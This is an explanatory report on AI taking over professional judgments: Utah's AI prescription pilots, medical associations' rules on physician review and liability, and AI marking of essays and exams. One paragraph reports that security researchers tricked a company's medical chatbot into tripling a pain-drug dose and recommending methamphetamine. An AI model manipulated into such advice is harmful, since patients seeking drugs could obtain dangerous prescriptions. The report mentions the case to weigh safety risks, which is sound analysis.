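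The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained more recent data, which the public radio station KUER published in October. According to a summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If those are the renewals that count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines can have qualified for phase two. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety concerns.

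If the doctors reviewed all of the completed renewals, the 13 cases make up a little over 2 per cent of them. That rate would be tolerable in phase one, because a doctor stops each of these renewals before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase three, 1,000 renewals with the same error rate would include about 22 such cases. A doctor who reviewed a tenth of the renewals would see about two of the 22, after the patients had received the drugs.

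It is not clear how serious these cases were. Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described every disagreement reported by then as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk, but Doctronic supplied those ratings. The state has since asked 10 volunteer clinicians to review the company's data, according to Nonalgorithmic.

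Axios reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the renewal tool into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, but the renewal tool has separate safeguards, including a block on controlled drugs. An ordinary patient who answers honestly is unlikely to trigger such failures, but someone who wants a drug has a reason to try to trick the system.

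### The Medical Licensing Board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on who may practise medicine, learned of the pilot only when the system was already running. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that without this review a patient might stay on unsuitable treatment "for months or years".

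The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They promised to involve the board more closely, but reminded members that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

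The state's reply fairly answered the charge that the AI was already renewing drugs unsupervised. It did not address the board's main objection, because phase one is meant to lead to phases in which the AI renews drugs without a doctor approving each renewal first. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had already told officials he feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

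The board described how renewals should work, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If most renewals happen this way, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than the doctor it replaces. Neither letter gives a figure for how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so we can't tell whether 13 safety concerns is a good or bad result.

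They also disagreed about who should decide. When the Associated Press looked at the programme in July, five AI specialists oversaw it, none of them a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA, which regulates medical software, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The board has gained some influence since July through a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and hears new proposals before the state approves them.

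### Acne prescriptions that no person writes

Nolla Health was the first company to meet the board before the state approved its pilot. On 5 October 2026 it began offering Utah adults a first prescription for mild to moderate acne. According to HealthDay (2026), the patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

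The pilot has three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before it goes out. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that each prescription needs two doctors, both licensed in Utah. For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes and a doctor reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent each month. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that rules a patient out.

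The state describes this standard as applying over hundreds of cases, but the first stage has only 100 patients. If the AI agreed with the doctors on 95 out of 100, its true rate of agreement could be from about 89 to 98 per cent. The Utah Department of Commerce holds Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs under another Utah agreement, to a stricter standard of more than 98 per cent agreement over the company's first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's signed agreement lists matching doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no figure.

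A lower threshold for acne is reasonable, since the wrong cream usually causes only red or peeling skin. But Nolla's software makes a harder judgment than Doctronic's. Doctronic's renews a treatment that a doctor chose after making a diagnosis, while Nolla's has to decide what the patient has and what to prescribe. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

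Two other pilots received approval at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Does Utah meet the conditions that made replacement acceptable elsewhere?

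AI replaced a doctor's judgment in eye screening and in the Swedish breast trial without much of this controversy. Both systems did one narrow task, and researchers could check the results against the patient's actual condition. Both could pass cases to a doctor. It was also clear that the developer would answer for a mistake in eye screening, and that the radiologist who read the scan would do so in Sweden.

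| Condition | Eye screening | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One disease, from photographs | Renewals only, but for about 190 drugs | Eight creams and gels for one condition |
| Measurable outcome | Compared with expert grading of better images | Agreement with doctors | Agreement with doctors |
| Route to a doctor | Every patient with a positive result | When the AI refers the case, or the patient or pharmacist asks | When the AI refers the case or the patient asks |
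| Who answers for harm | The developer | A named doctor and an insured company, on paper | A named doctor and an insured company, on paper |

Nolla's task is as narrow as eye screening. Doctronic's is broader, even though the system can only approve a renewal or refer the patient, because approving safely requires different knowledge for a blood thinner, an antidepressant and a thyroid drug. Counting the first 250 renewals separately for each group of medicines is a sensible response, though each group still contains many drugs.

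Neither pilot yet meets the second condition. A high rate of agreement with doctors would be reassuring evidence that the AI does what doctors do, but it wouldn't show whether patients took their drugs more regularly or ended up in hospital less often, which are the outcomes the pilot was meant to improve. The state could measure these outcomes by comparing patients who use the service with similar patients who don't, or better, by offering it at random. Three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had left most of those measurements to later phases, when fewer doctors will be checking the AI.

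Patients in Utah can always ask for a doctor, but this is most useful to those who already suspect a problem. The rest depend on the AI system to detect that their case needs a doctor. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues say they found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write that rules "cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs regular blood tests, might honestly report that she has had her test without knowing that the result was abnormal. A pharmacist could catch some errors of this kind, but may not have the result either.

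Responsibility for harm is the most confused part of the arrangement. The state says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". Yet under the agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division will not discipline a clinician solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises, if he has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it removes much of the accountability the name is supposed to guarantee, and a patient who reads the name on the label has no reason to suspect that.

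She can still sue, because the agreement leaves her legal remedies intact, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of service deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require disputes to go to individual arbitration. The state now says that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and its slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

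Even with better terms, a patient may struggle to prove her case. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic has promised to log every decision the system makes, so the evidence should exist, but a patient who wanted to show she had told the AI about a side effect might have to get that log from the company she was suing.

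## What do medical bodies ask of doctors who use AI, and can doctors do it?

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, issues ethical guidance for doctors. Its current statement on AI, from October 2025, requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and to keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care (WMA, 2025). Under this physician-in-the-loop principle, a nurse or pharmacist can advise but can't give the final approval. If Utah applied this principle, Doctronic could never leave the first phase of its pilot there.

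The WMA asked for less when it joined organisations of dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists in a statement to the 79th World Health Assembly. They wanted "licensed health professionals" to keep final clinical authority, which is easier to arrange in places with few doctors.

### The World Medical Association's old and new statements

The 2025 statement replaced one from 2019 that contained no duty to review every output. The WMA (2019) expected doctors to understand AI methods before relying on a recommendation, but it had less reason to worry about unreviewed decisions because it defined health care AI as systems that augment clinicians' work and do not replace it. Autonomous systems therefore fell outside the statement.

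The old statement was also clearer about who should pay for mistakes. The WMA said developers should be liable for harm from malfunctions or inaccurate output, because they usually know most about a system's risks and can best reduce them. It said anyone who requires the use of a system should be liable too. Under that rule, the developer would pay for the missed lung cancer, and so would the hospital if it had ordered its radiologists to use the software. But this passage was in a discussion of challenges, and none of the WMA's formal recommendations mentioned liability.

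| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that augment clinicians' work | All medical AI, including some that performs well-defined tasks independently |
| The doctor's duty | Understand the methods | Review all outputs before they shape care |
| Who answers for a wrong output | Developers, and those who make use compulsory | The physician has final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment; liability is shared in proportion to each party's role |

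The new statement's preamble is hard to reconcile with its physician-in-the-loop principle. The preamble allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks "independently but always under human accountability", yet the principle covers all outputs. The two could be consistent if the software measures the lung spot unaided and a doctor then checks the measurement, but "independently" would then mean very little, since all software calculates unaided.

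The more natural reading is that the output takes effect without a doctor approving it, as with an eye-screening system. An all-clear from such a system shapes the patient's care, though no physician has looked at it. The preamble seems to permit this, but the physician-in-the-loop principle forbids it. The WMA could remove the conflict by listing the tasks that qualify for an exception and the evidence a system needs first. Until it does, a cautious doctor would follow the stricter rule, which the WMA repeats in its paragraphs on accountability and clinical judgment.

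The WMA's position on responsibility is easier to defend, because a radiologist could be accountable for the diagnosis while the developer bore most of the liability. But the WMA uses "accountability" for both, writing in one paragraph that it must always lie with the physician and in another that it should not default to a single actor.

Even with better wording, the doctor would be worse off than in 2019. If a physician has to review every AI output, then a physician has played some part in every error. If liability is also proportional to each party's role, she would almost certainly bear some of it, though perhaps only a small share.

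The WMA also asks hospitals to test AI systems in real use, monitor them afterwards, help doctors maintain their skills and plan for system failure. It says nobody may use the data that AI systems collect about doctors to penalise them or to set "unrealistic performance quotas". A hospital would break this rule if it used its software's logs to hold overrides against a radiologist or to demand sixty approvals in ten minutes.

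### What other medical bodies ask

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. But Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates to the same meeting also told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools. Such tools would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and come with data that outsiders can audit. The AMA's policies thus have the same tension as the WMA's, but the AMA's rule is looser, since a doctor could direct a system to renew a patient's prescription without checking each renewal.

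The AMA was firmer about insurers. It opposes replacing a physician's review with AI when an insurer decides whether to pay for care. In an AMA survey quoted in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61 per cent of physicians feared that AI was leading insurers to refuse more requests. Doctors have a financial interest in these decisions, as do patients.

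In October the AMA published guidance on agentic AI, meaning AI that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, by Kallur, gives the guidance's central principle as "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Supervision can therefore be lighter for a system with a good record, which the WMA's rule does not allow, and closer for one that fails to prove itself. Under the guidance, accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, which are close to the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge.

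A second AMA framework, later that month, divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that can leave a hospital or doctor paying for a developer's mistake. In November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

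The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose members are mainly internal medicine specialists, wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board on 25 June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair (ACP, 2026). It said that agreement with doctors is not enough, and asked for studies of whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves or refuses refills. The ACP also wants "appropriate physician oversight" to continue, so it is unclear whether any amount of evidence would persuade it to give up case-by-case review. It also warns that doctors put undue trust in automated recommendations, which is a reason to doubt that the oversight it asks for would work.

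| Body | What doctors should do | What institutions and developers should do | What the body opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMA, October 2025 | Review all outputs before they shape care; maintain their own skills | Test and monitor systems; train doctors; prepare for failures | Penalising doctors with data AI collects; making AI use a condition of a licence or payment |
| AMA, June 2026 | Direct the autonomous tools used in their patients' care | Supply auditable evidence of safety; insurers explain refusals and audit their tools at least yearly | AI in place of a physician's review of insurance coverage |
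| AMA, October and November 2026 | Check what a tool does, the evidence for it and what happens if it fails | Define what the AI may do and who oversees it; vendors pay for harm from defective products | Licensing AI as a physician |
| ACP on Utah, June 2026 | Review each renewal before it takes effect | Provide independent evidence; report harm and near misses | Autonomous renewals without that evidence and oversight |

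The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Its 2024 report places most of the responsibility on the individual doctor. A doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its advice, and should be able to explain why she followed or departed from it. This emphasis is understandable, because the boards have power over doctors but not over software companies. But the federation evidently considers the matter unsettled. In November 2026 it and the AMA released the proceedings of a joint forum, with liability among the priorities, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026).

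In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks that people stay in control of medical decisions and that institutions make sure trained staff use AI under suitable conditions. The WHO, the FDA and the European Union are among the authorities that recommend clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them.

### The thyroid nodule

In *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this recommendation moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who in effect guarantee the safety of a product they didn't design. Medicine borrowed the idea of a person in the loop from engineering so that hospitals could adopt AI quickly and still call it safe. The idea assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can look after their patients and also catch the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't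 see.

They give the example of an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. She sees a lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output and it is wrong, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she rejects it and it is right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and she may be liable for the delay.

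To override the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Accepting its output takes no such effort, whoever turns out to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that she meets this conflict 100 times and the AI is right in 10 of them. If she always follows the AI, 90 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, and few of them are likely to sue. If she always overrides it, she spares those 90 patients but has to write 100 justifications, and 10 patients with a delayed diagnosis have a reason to sue her. Which policy is better for patients depends on how the harm of an unnecessary biopsy compares with the harm of a delay, but her own legal risk is lower if she does the biopsy.

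Experiments with mock jurors suggest that she is right to worry. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist had made the same error in both versions. They tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong.

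Jurors hear expert witnesses and have to reach a verdict together, whereas the people in this study only read a short account of a case. The result still fits the thyroid case well. A juror who learns only that the AI was right about this patient may think the doctor ignored an obvious warning. The juror will judge her more fairly after also hearing that nine in ten such warnings were false.

The AMA adopted a policy on 9 November to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

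This would ease the endocrinologist's fear of overriding the tool. But unless legislators added conditions, it would also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. A fairer law would protect a doctor who examined the patient and recorded a reason at the time. The policy also doesn't clearly help a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from the tool. She has not declined its advice, and a tool may not be defective if its maker openly states that it is wrong about one patient in twenty.

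### Liability sinks

Doctors in Britain have similar fears. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that companies which use a clinician as a final check may turn her into a "liability sink". She would absorb legal liability from the people whose earlier decisions contributed to the harm, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a component. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, with more emphasis on who pays.

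Their research used mock consultations between experienced National Health Service clinicians and actors playing patients. The clinicians had to decide whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin, or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. Each held three consultations under different arrangements, drawn at random from six. In the most common kind of arrangement, the tool recommended a treatment. In another, it only displayed relevant information, such as the risk that the womb would rupture, which the clinicians generally preferred.

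Their reasons concerned patients as well as lawsuits. One clinician complained that the tool had overlooked a woman's trauma from her previous delivery. Another found that a recommendation made an uncertain decision look clear-cut. Clinicians and actors all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A court might decide otherwise, but a doctor who expects to be liable will practise accordingly.

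Lawton and colleagues consider product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, hard to apply to AI. Until governments revise it, they recommend that hospitals use only AI tools that provide information. They point out that an AI's output will seldom be obviously wrong. A clinician who disagrees with it is usually rejecting a course of action that other competent doctors might defend, and if the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask why she rejected it.

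Their proposal would remove that question, because there would be no recommendation for the clinician to override. It would do less to limit the software's influence. Displaying a high risk of rupture comes close to recommending a caesarean, and the clinician may rely on a wrong figure as readily as on wrong advice. The mock consultations showed which arrangement clinicians liked, but not whether their patients would do better with it.

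### How long would it take to check everything?

*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a Duke Health comment by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, lists what clinicians need for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Training can supply some of the knowledge and a hospital can grant the authority, but time is harder to find.

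A hypothetical primary care doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each and receives 100 AI outputs. All the figures below are illustrative.

| AI output | Number a day | Minutes to review each properly | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft notes of visits | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Flags on test results | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Suggested diagnoses or treatments | 10 | 5 | 50 |
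| All outputs | 100 | | 210 |

Reviewing everything takes three and a half hours. With five hours of appointments, that makes an eight-and-a-half-hour day, not counting phone calls or lunch. If she can spare only one hour for review, she has an average of 36 seconds for each output. She could sensibly spend 50 minutes of that hour on the ten suggested diagnoses and treatments, but that would leave about seven seconds for each of the other 90 outputs.

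Checking the AI's draft note may well take less time than writing one, so she could review every note in full and still finish earlier than before. But many flags and suggestions are extra work. Her hospital can switch off the less useful ones or give her fewer patients, but it can't keep adding outputs to the same working day and expect her to review them all.

The World Medical Association (WMA) requires a physician to review every output that shapes care, so a doctor can't choose which ones to skip. A mistake in a draft note may seem minor, but another doctor could rely on it months later. A rule that matched the level of review to the risk would be easier to follow honestly. The WMA already accepts something similar for explanations, which should be more detailed when the clinical risk is higher or the system has more autonomy.

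HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *The Lancet* that doctors' review of AI output often becomes cursory approval under time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. They say such review gives people symbolic reassurance more than protection.

More time alone would not be enough for doctors to oversee AI well. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may struggle to notice when an AI system malfunctions. Making them assess the case independently did not improve their oversight. The researchers caution that doctors might do better with more information about the patient or specific training in oversight, and suggest that hospitals and developers share accountability.

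That suggestion makes sense because some faults are almost impossible to detect from a single case. A radiologist who sees the software miss one cancer can't tell whether the error was rare or reflects a fault that affects every patient with scarred lungs. Her hospital could find out by comparing a few thousand reports with the patients' later diagnoses. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the checks a national regulator can make, those a hospital must make in its own setting, and those left to the clinician in the room.

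Regulators could also find out how much an AI system's safety depends on that clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that evaluators test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight. Hospitals would then know roughly how safe a system is when nobody has time to check it.

### Why patients may still want a doctor's name

The medical bodies have a good reply to these objections. A patient whose cancer went undetected for a year needs someone who can explain what happened and answer her questions. A licensing board can investigate a careless doctor, restrict her practice or take away her licence, but it cannot do this to software. Governments seem to find this argument persuasive. The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) concludes that US states will let AI support care, and sometimes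 deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

A developer's promise to pay, as in eye screening, is valuable but doesn't serve the same purpose. The patient would get her money, but the company has never met her and may be unable to tell her why nobody repeated the scan.

The WMA wants doctors to tell patients about the AI's role where possible, and wants patients to be able to dispute its recommendations. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, partly because patients may worry if they hear that the doctor and the AI disagreed. The WMA's approach fits better with the case for a named doctor, because a patient can't ask whether her radiologist checked the draft if she doesn't know that software wrote it.

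The argument also does not justify everything the WMA asks for. It supports having a doctor who can explain the decision, but how well a doctor can explain it depends on how well they know the case. A radiologist who had ten seconds for each report can tell the patient only that she relied on the software. Taking away her licence would not protect the next patient, because her replacement would face the same quota.

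The AMA's October guidance would treat her more fairly because it bases responsibility on what each party knew, controlled and could have prevented. Most of the responsibility would then pass to the managers who set the pace. But a medical board can discipline only the people it licenses, and many hospital managers are not doctors.

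## Which of a teacher's judgments can be handed to AI?

A teacher with software that proposes a mark for every essay is in much the same position as the radiologist with sixty draft reports. She can read each essay and decide the mark herself, or accept the proposed marks without reading the essays. But marking is only one part of her work, and the parts differ in how much judgment they take and how easily someone can correct a mistake.

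A 15-year-old hands in a history essay on the causes of the First World War. His teacher has already prepared the lessons and explained the topic. She will comment on the essay, grade it and, at the end of the year, help decide whether he joins the advanced class.

| Task | The judgment it takes | What the pupil loses if no person makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing material | What this class knows already and what it should meet next | Little, if the teacher checks the material before using it |
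| Explaining | Why he is confused, and which explanation might help | Someone who notices that he has stopped following |
| Giving feedback | Which fault to mention first, and how bluntly | A reader who remembers what he could do last month |
| Marking for a grade | How well the work meets the criteria, including in ways their authors did not foresee | Someone who can defend the mark if he challenges it |
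| Deciding on placement, progress or discipline | What is fair to him, given his circumstances and the other pupils | A hearing from the person who decides |

Preparation is the easiest task to hand over, because the teacher can catch a bad worksheet before her pupils see it. Decisions about placement and discipline are the hardest. The California State Student Association complained in February 2026 that unreliable AI-detection tools had led to false accusations of cheating, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). A teacher who suspects an essay can compare it with the pupil's earlier work and ask him to explain a paragraph, whereas a detector produces only a score. The EU's AI Act treats systems for grading, placing or monitoring students as high-risk. Marking is harder to hand over than preparation but easier than placement or discipline, and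 researchers have studied it much more closely than the other tasks.

### Language models against human markers

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments from three English universities. Academic staff had already marked them for the students' degrees. The models were given no examples of marked work. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that a model and the staff put the assignments in the same order, and 0 means that their orders were unrelated.

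| University | Rank correlation with staff, best model | Same degree class as staff, range over the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.67 | 55–62% |
| Nottingham | 0.46 | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 34–37% |

The level of agreement between human markers is not a very demanding standard for AI to meet. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of a psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and was lower on some optional ones. The best model at Cambridge was well within that range, and the best model at each of the other two universities was slightly below it.

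All three models bunched their marks around 60, a more serious problem that the average hides. They were fairly accurate on work that staff had marked in the low 60s, but on average they marked work below 50 about 12 points too high and first-class work (70 or above) about 12 points too low. With errors of that size, an essay that staff gave 45 would get 57 and one they gave 75 would get 63, so essays three degree classes apart would end up in neighbouring classes.

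Any second marker would produce some bunching, because a first marker who gives a 75 is sometimes being generous. If two human markers spread their marks equally and their marks correlate at between 0.47 and 0.93, a ten-point difference in one's marks will shrink to about five to nine points in the other's. In the models' marks, it shrank to about three points. Neither telling the models to avoid bunching nor giving them the university's full marking criteria made any of them more accurate.

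When Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for between 87 and 99 per cent of the assignments, depending on the model. But all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with about 19 per cent if their errors had been independent. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found a similar pattern in programming courses, where 18 models mostly agreed with each other but not much with the teachers. A university therefore can't rely on a second model to check the first as it would rely on a second marker.

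Corsi and colleagues also tested how far marks followed measurable features of the writing, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features, together with the university, explained 11 per cent of the variation in staff marks and between 32 and 37 per cent of the variation in each model's marks. The models gave higher marks to writing with complex sentences, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with staff marks. A student who understands the subject but writes plainly, perhaps in a second language, could therefore lose marks if a model did the marking.

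### When the model agrees better than the examiners do

School exams have produced much better results. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, practice versions of the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked every answer independently. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, a company that sells AI marking, and the answers came from its mock exams.

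They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical marks, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In English, the kappa between the two examiners was 0.65, while the best model's kappa with them was 0.75 on average. The best model's kappa was also higher than the examiners' in science (0.74 against 0.69) and slightly higher in maths (0.86 against 0.84).

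A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other because each examiner makes chance errors, and a comparison of two examiners includes both sets of errors. If we treat the kappas as correlations and assume that the examiners' errors are unrelated, a single examiner's marks correlate with the true marks at the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81, and the best model's at about 0.93. The model would then be a better guide than one examiner to the mark that a large panel would settle on.

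This is evidence in favour of AI marking, although Fox and colleagues tested only eight English questions and picked the best model after seeing the results. Average agreement can also be high even when there are large errors on the best and worst work. GCSE examiners award marks question by question against a published scheme, which the models also received, while degree markers apply broad criteria to a whole essay. That probably explains much of the difference from the university results, but neither study tested it.

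A model may also agree with an examiner because it has learned that person's habits. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), human markers agreed with each other at only 0.55 on average, while models trained on 1,483 marks from one examiner agreed with him at up to 0.73. If he was too strict, the models will be too strict with every student.

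An AI can also give the same mark as a teacher for different reasons. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) compared a model that simply proposed a mark with a system that built up the mark in steps from the curriculum. The simple method came closer to the human marker's marks. A school may therefore have to choose between the more accurate mark and one that a teacher can explain to the pupil who wrote the essay.

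### How Texas decides which answers people read

Texas already uses automated scoring for the written answers in its state tests, STAAR. A redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions, which take people a long time to score. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to the Texas Tribune (2024). The scoring engine was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice, and its scores are meant to match those a person would have given.

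The engine scores every answer first, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25 per cent to human scorers, including unusual answers and those the engine scored with low confidence. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide for Texas schools, unusual answers include those that are blank, very short, largely copied, off-topic or in another language, and those with ideas the engine doesn't recognise.

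Out of 10,000 answers, people therefore read at least 2,500, and up to 7,500 pupils get a score that no person has considered, so for them the engine replaces the human scorer. Like sending a radiologist only the doubtful scans, this approach works only if the engine assigns low confidence to the answers it is likely to score wrongly.

The Texas Education Agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, gives some reassurance. The engine did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that they were the right ones to send to people, and its scores on a random sample met the agency's standards for every question. A random sample can show that the engine is accurate for the state as a whole, but it can't help a pupil outside the sample whose original but plainly worded answer was given a low score with high confidence. Unless she or her school challenges the score,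 nobody will discover the mistake.

### The 2020 A-levels

In 2020, England graded students using a system that didn't involve AI and whose results looked right in total but wrong to individuals. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Schools instead sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, along with a ranking of their students in each subject.

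Overall, the teachers' grades were much higher than in previous years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to correct this. For each subject at each school, the model estimated how many students should get each grade, mainly from the school's recent results and the students' earlier attainment. It then assigned the grades in rank order. If a school entered 20 students for history and the model allowed it two A grades, the student ranked third got a B at best, however good her essays had been over the two years.

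Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, because the model had too little data on them. This tended to help private schools, which have more small classes. The results students received on 13 August showed that the model had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Each student then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

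The model still used the teachers' rankings, but it settled the grade, so it replaced their judgment as much as a language model would have. A more accurate formula would not have answered the student who was third in her class, because she objected that her grade depended on other students' results. The teachers' grades weren't clearly fair either, since some teachers are more generous than others and a student with a cautious one had no remedy. The episode is better evidence that people want someone to consider their own work than that teachers grade accurately.

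### Advising a tutor and standing in for a class

In instruction, two randomised trials show the difference between helping a teacher and replacing one. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) worked with a company whose tutors teach maths by text chat. The students were in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools in the southern United States, and all had scored below grade level on the state test. The researchers gave about half of 783 tutors an AI tool to use when a student made a mistake. When the tutor pressed a button, the tool suggested three replies modelled on how experienced teachers think about errors. The tutor could send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

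Over about seven weeks, students passed the short test at the end of the lesson in 66 per cent of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62 per cent when the tutor did not. For the lowest-rated tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56 to 65 per cent. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often offered empty praise such as "good try". Some tutors complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying, a kind of judgment the design leaves to tutors.

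The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues contrast this with coaching programmes, which cost at least $4,800 per teacher. But they found no significant improvement in end-of-year maths scores. The trial was a poor test of the tool's effect on those scores, because students changed tutors often and most had sessions both with and without the tool. It also can't show whether the tutors got better at responding to mistakes or would go back to "good try" without the button.

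In the Harvard trial, an AI tutor took the place of a class. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes how Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer, and his colleagues tested the tutor on fewer than 200 undergraduates in the autumn of 2023. Each student studied surface tension and fluid flow a week apart, one in class and the other in their room with the AI tutor. They took short tests before and after each session. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged.

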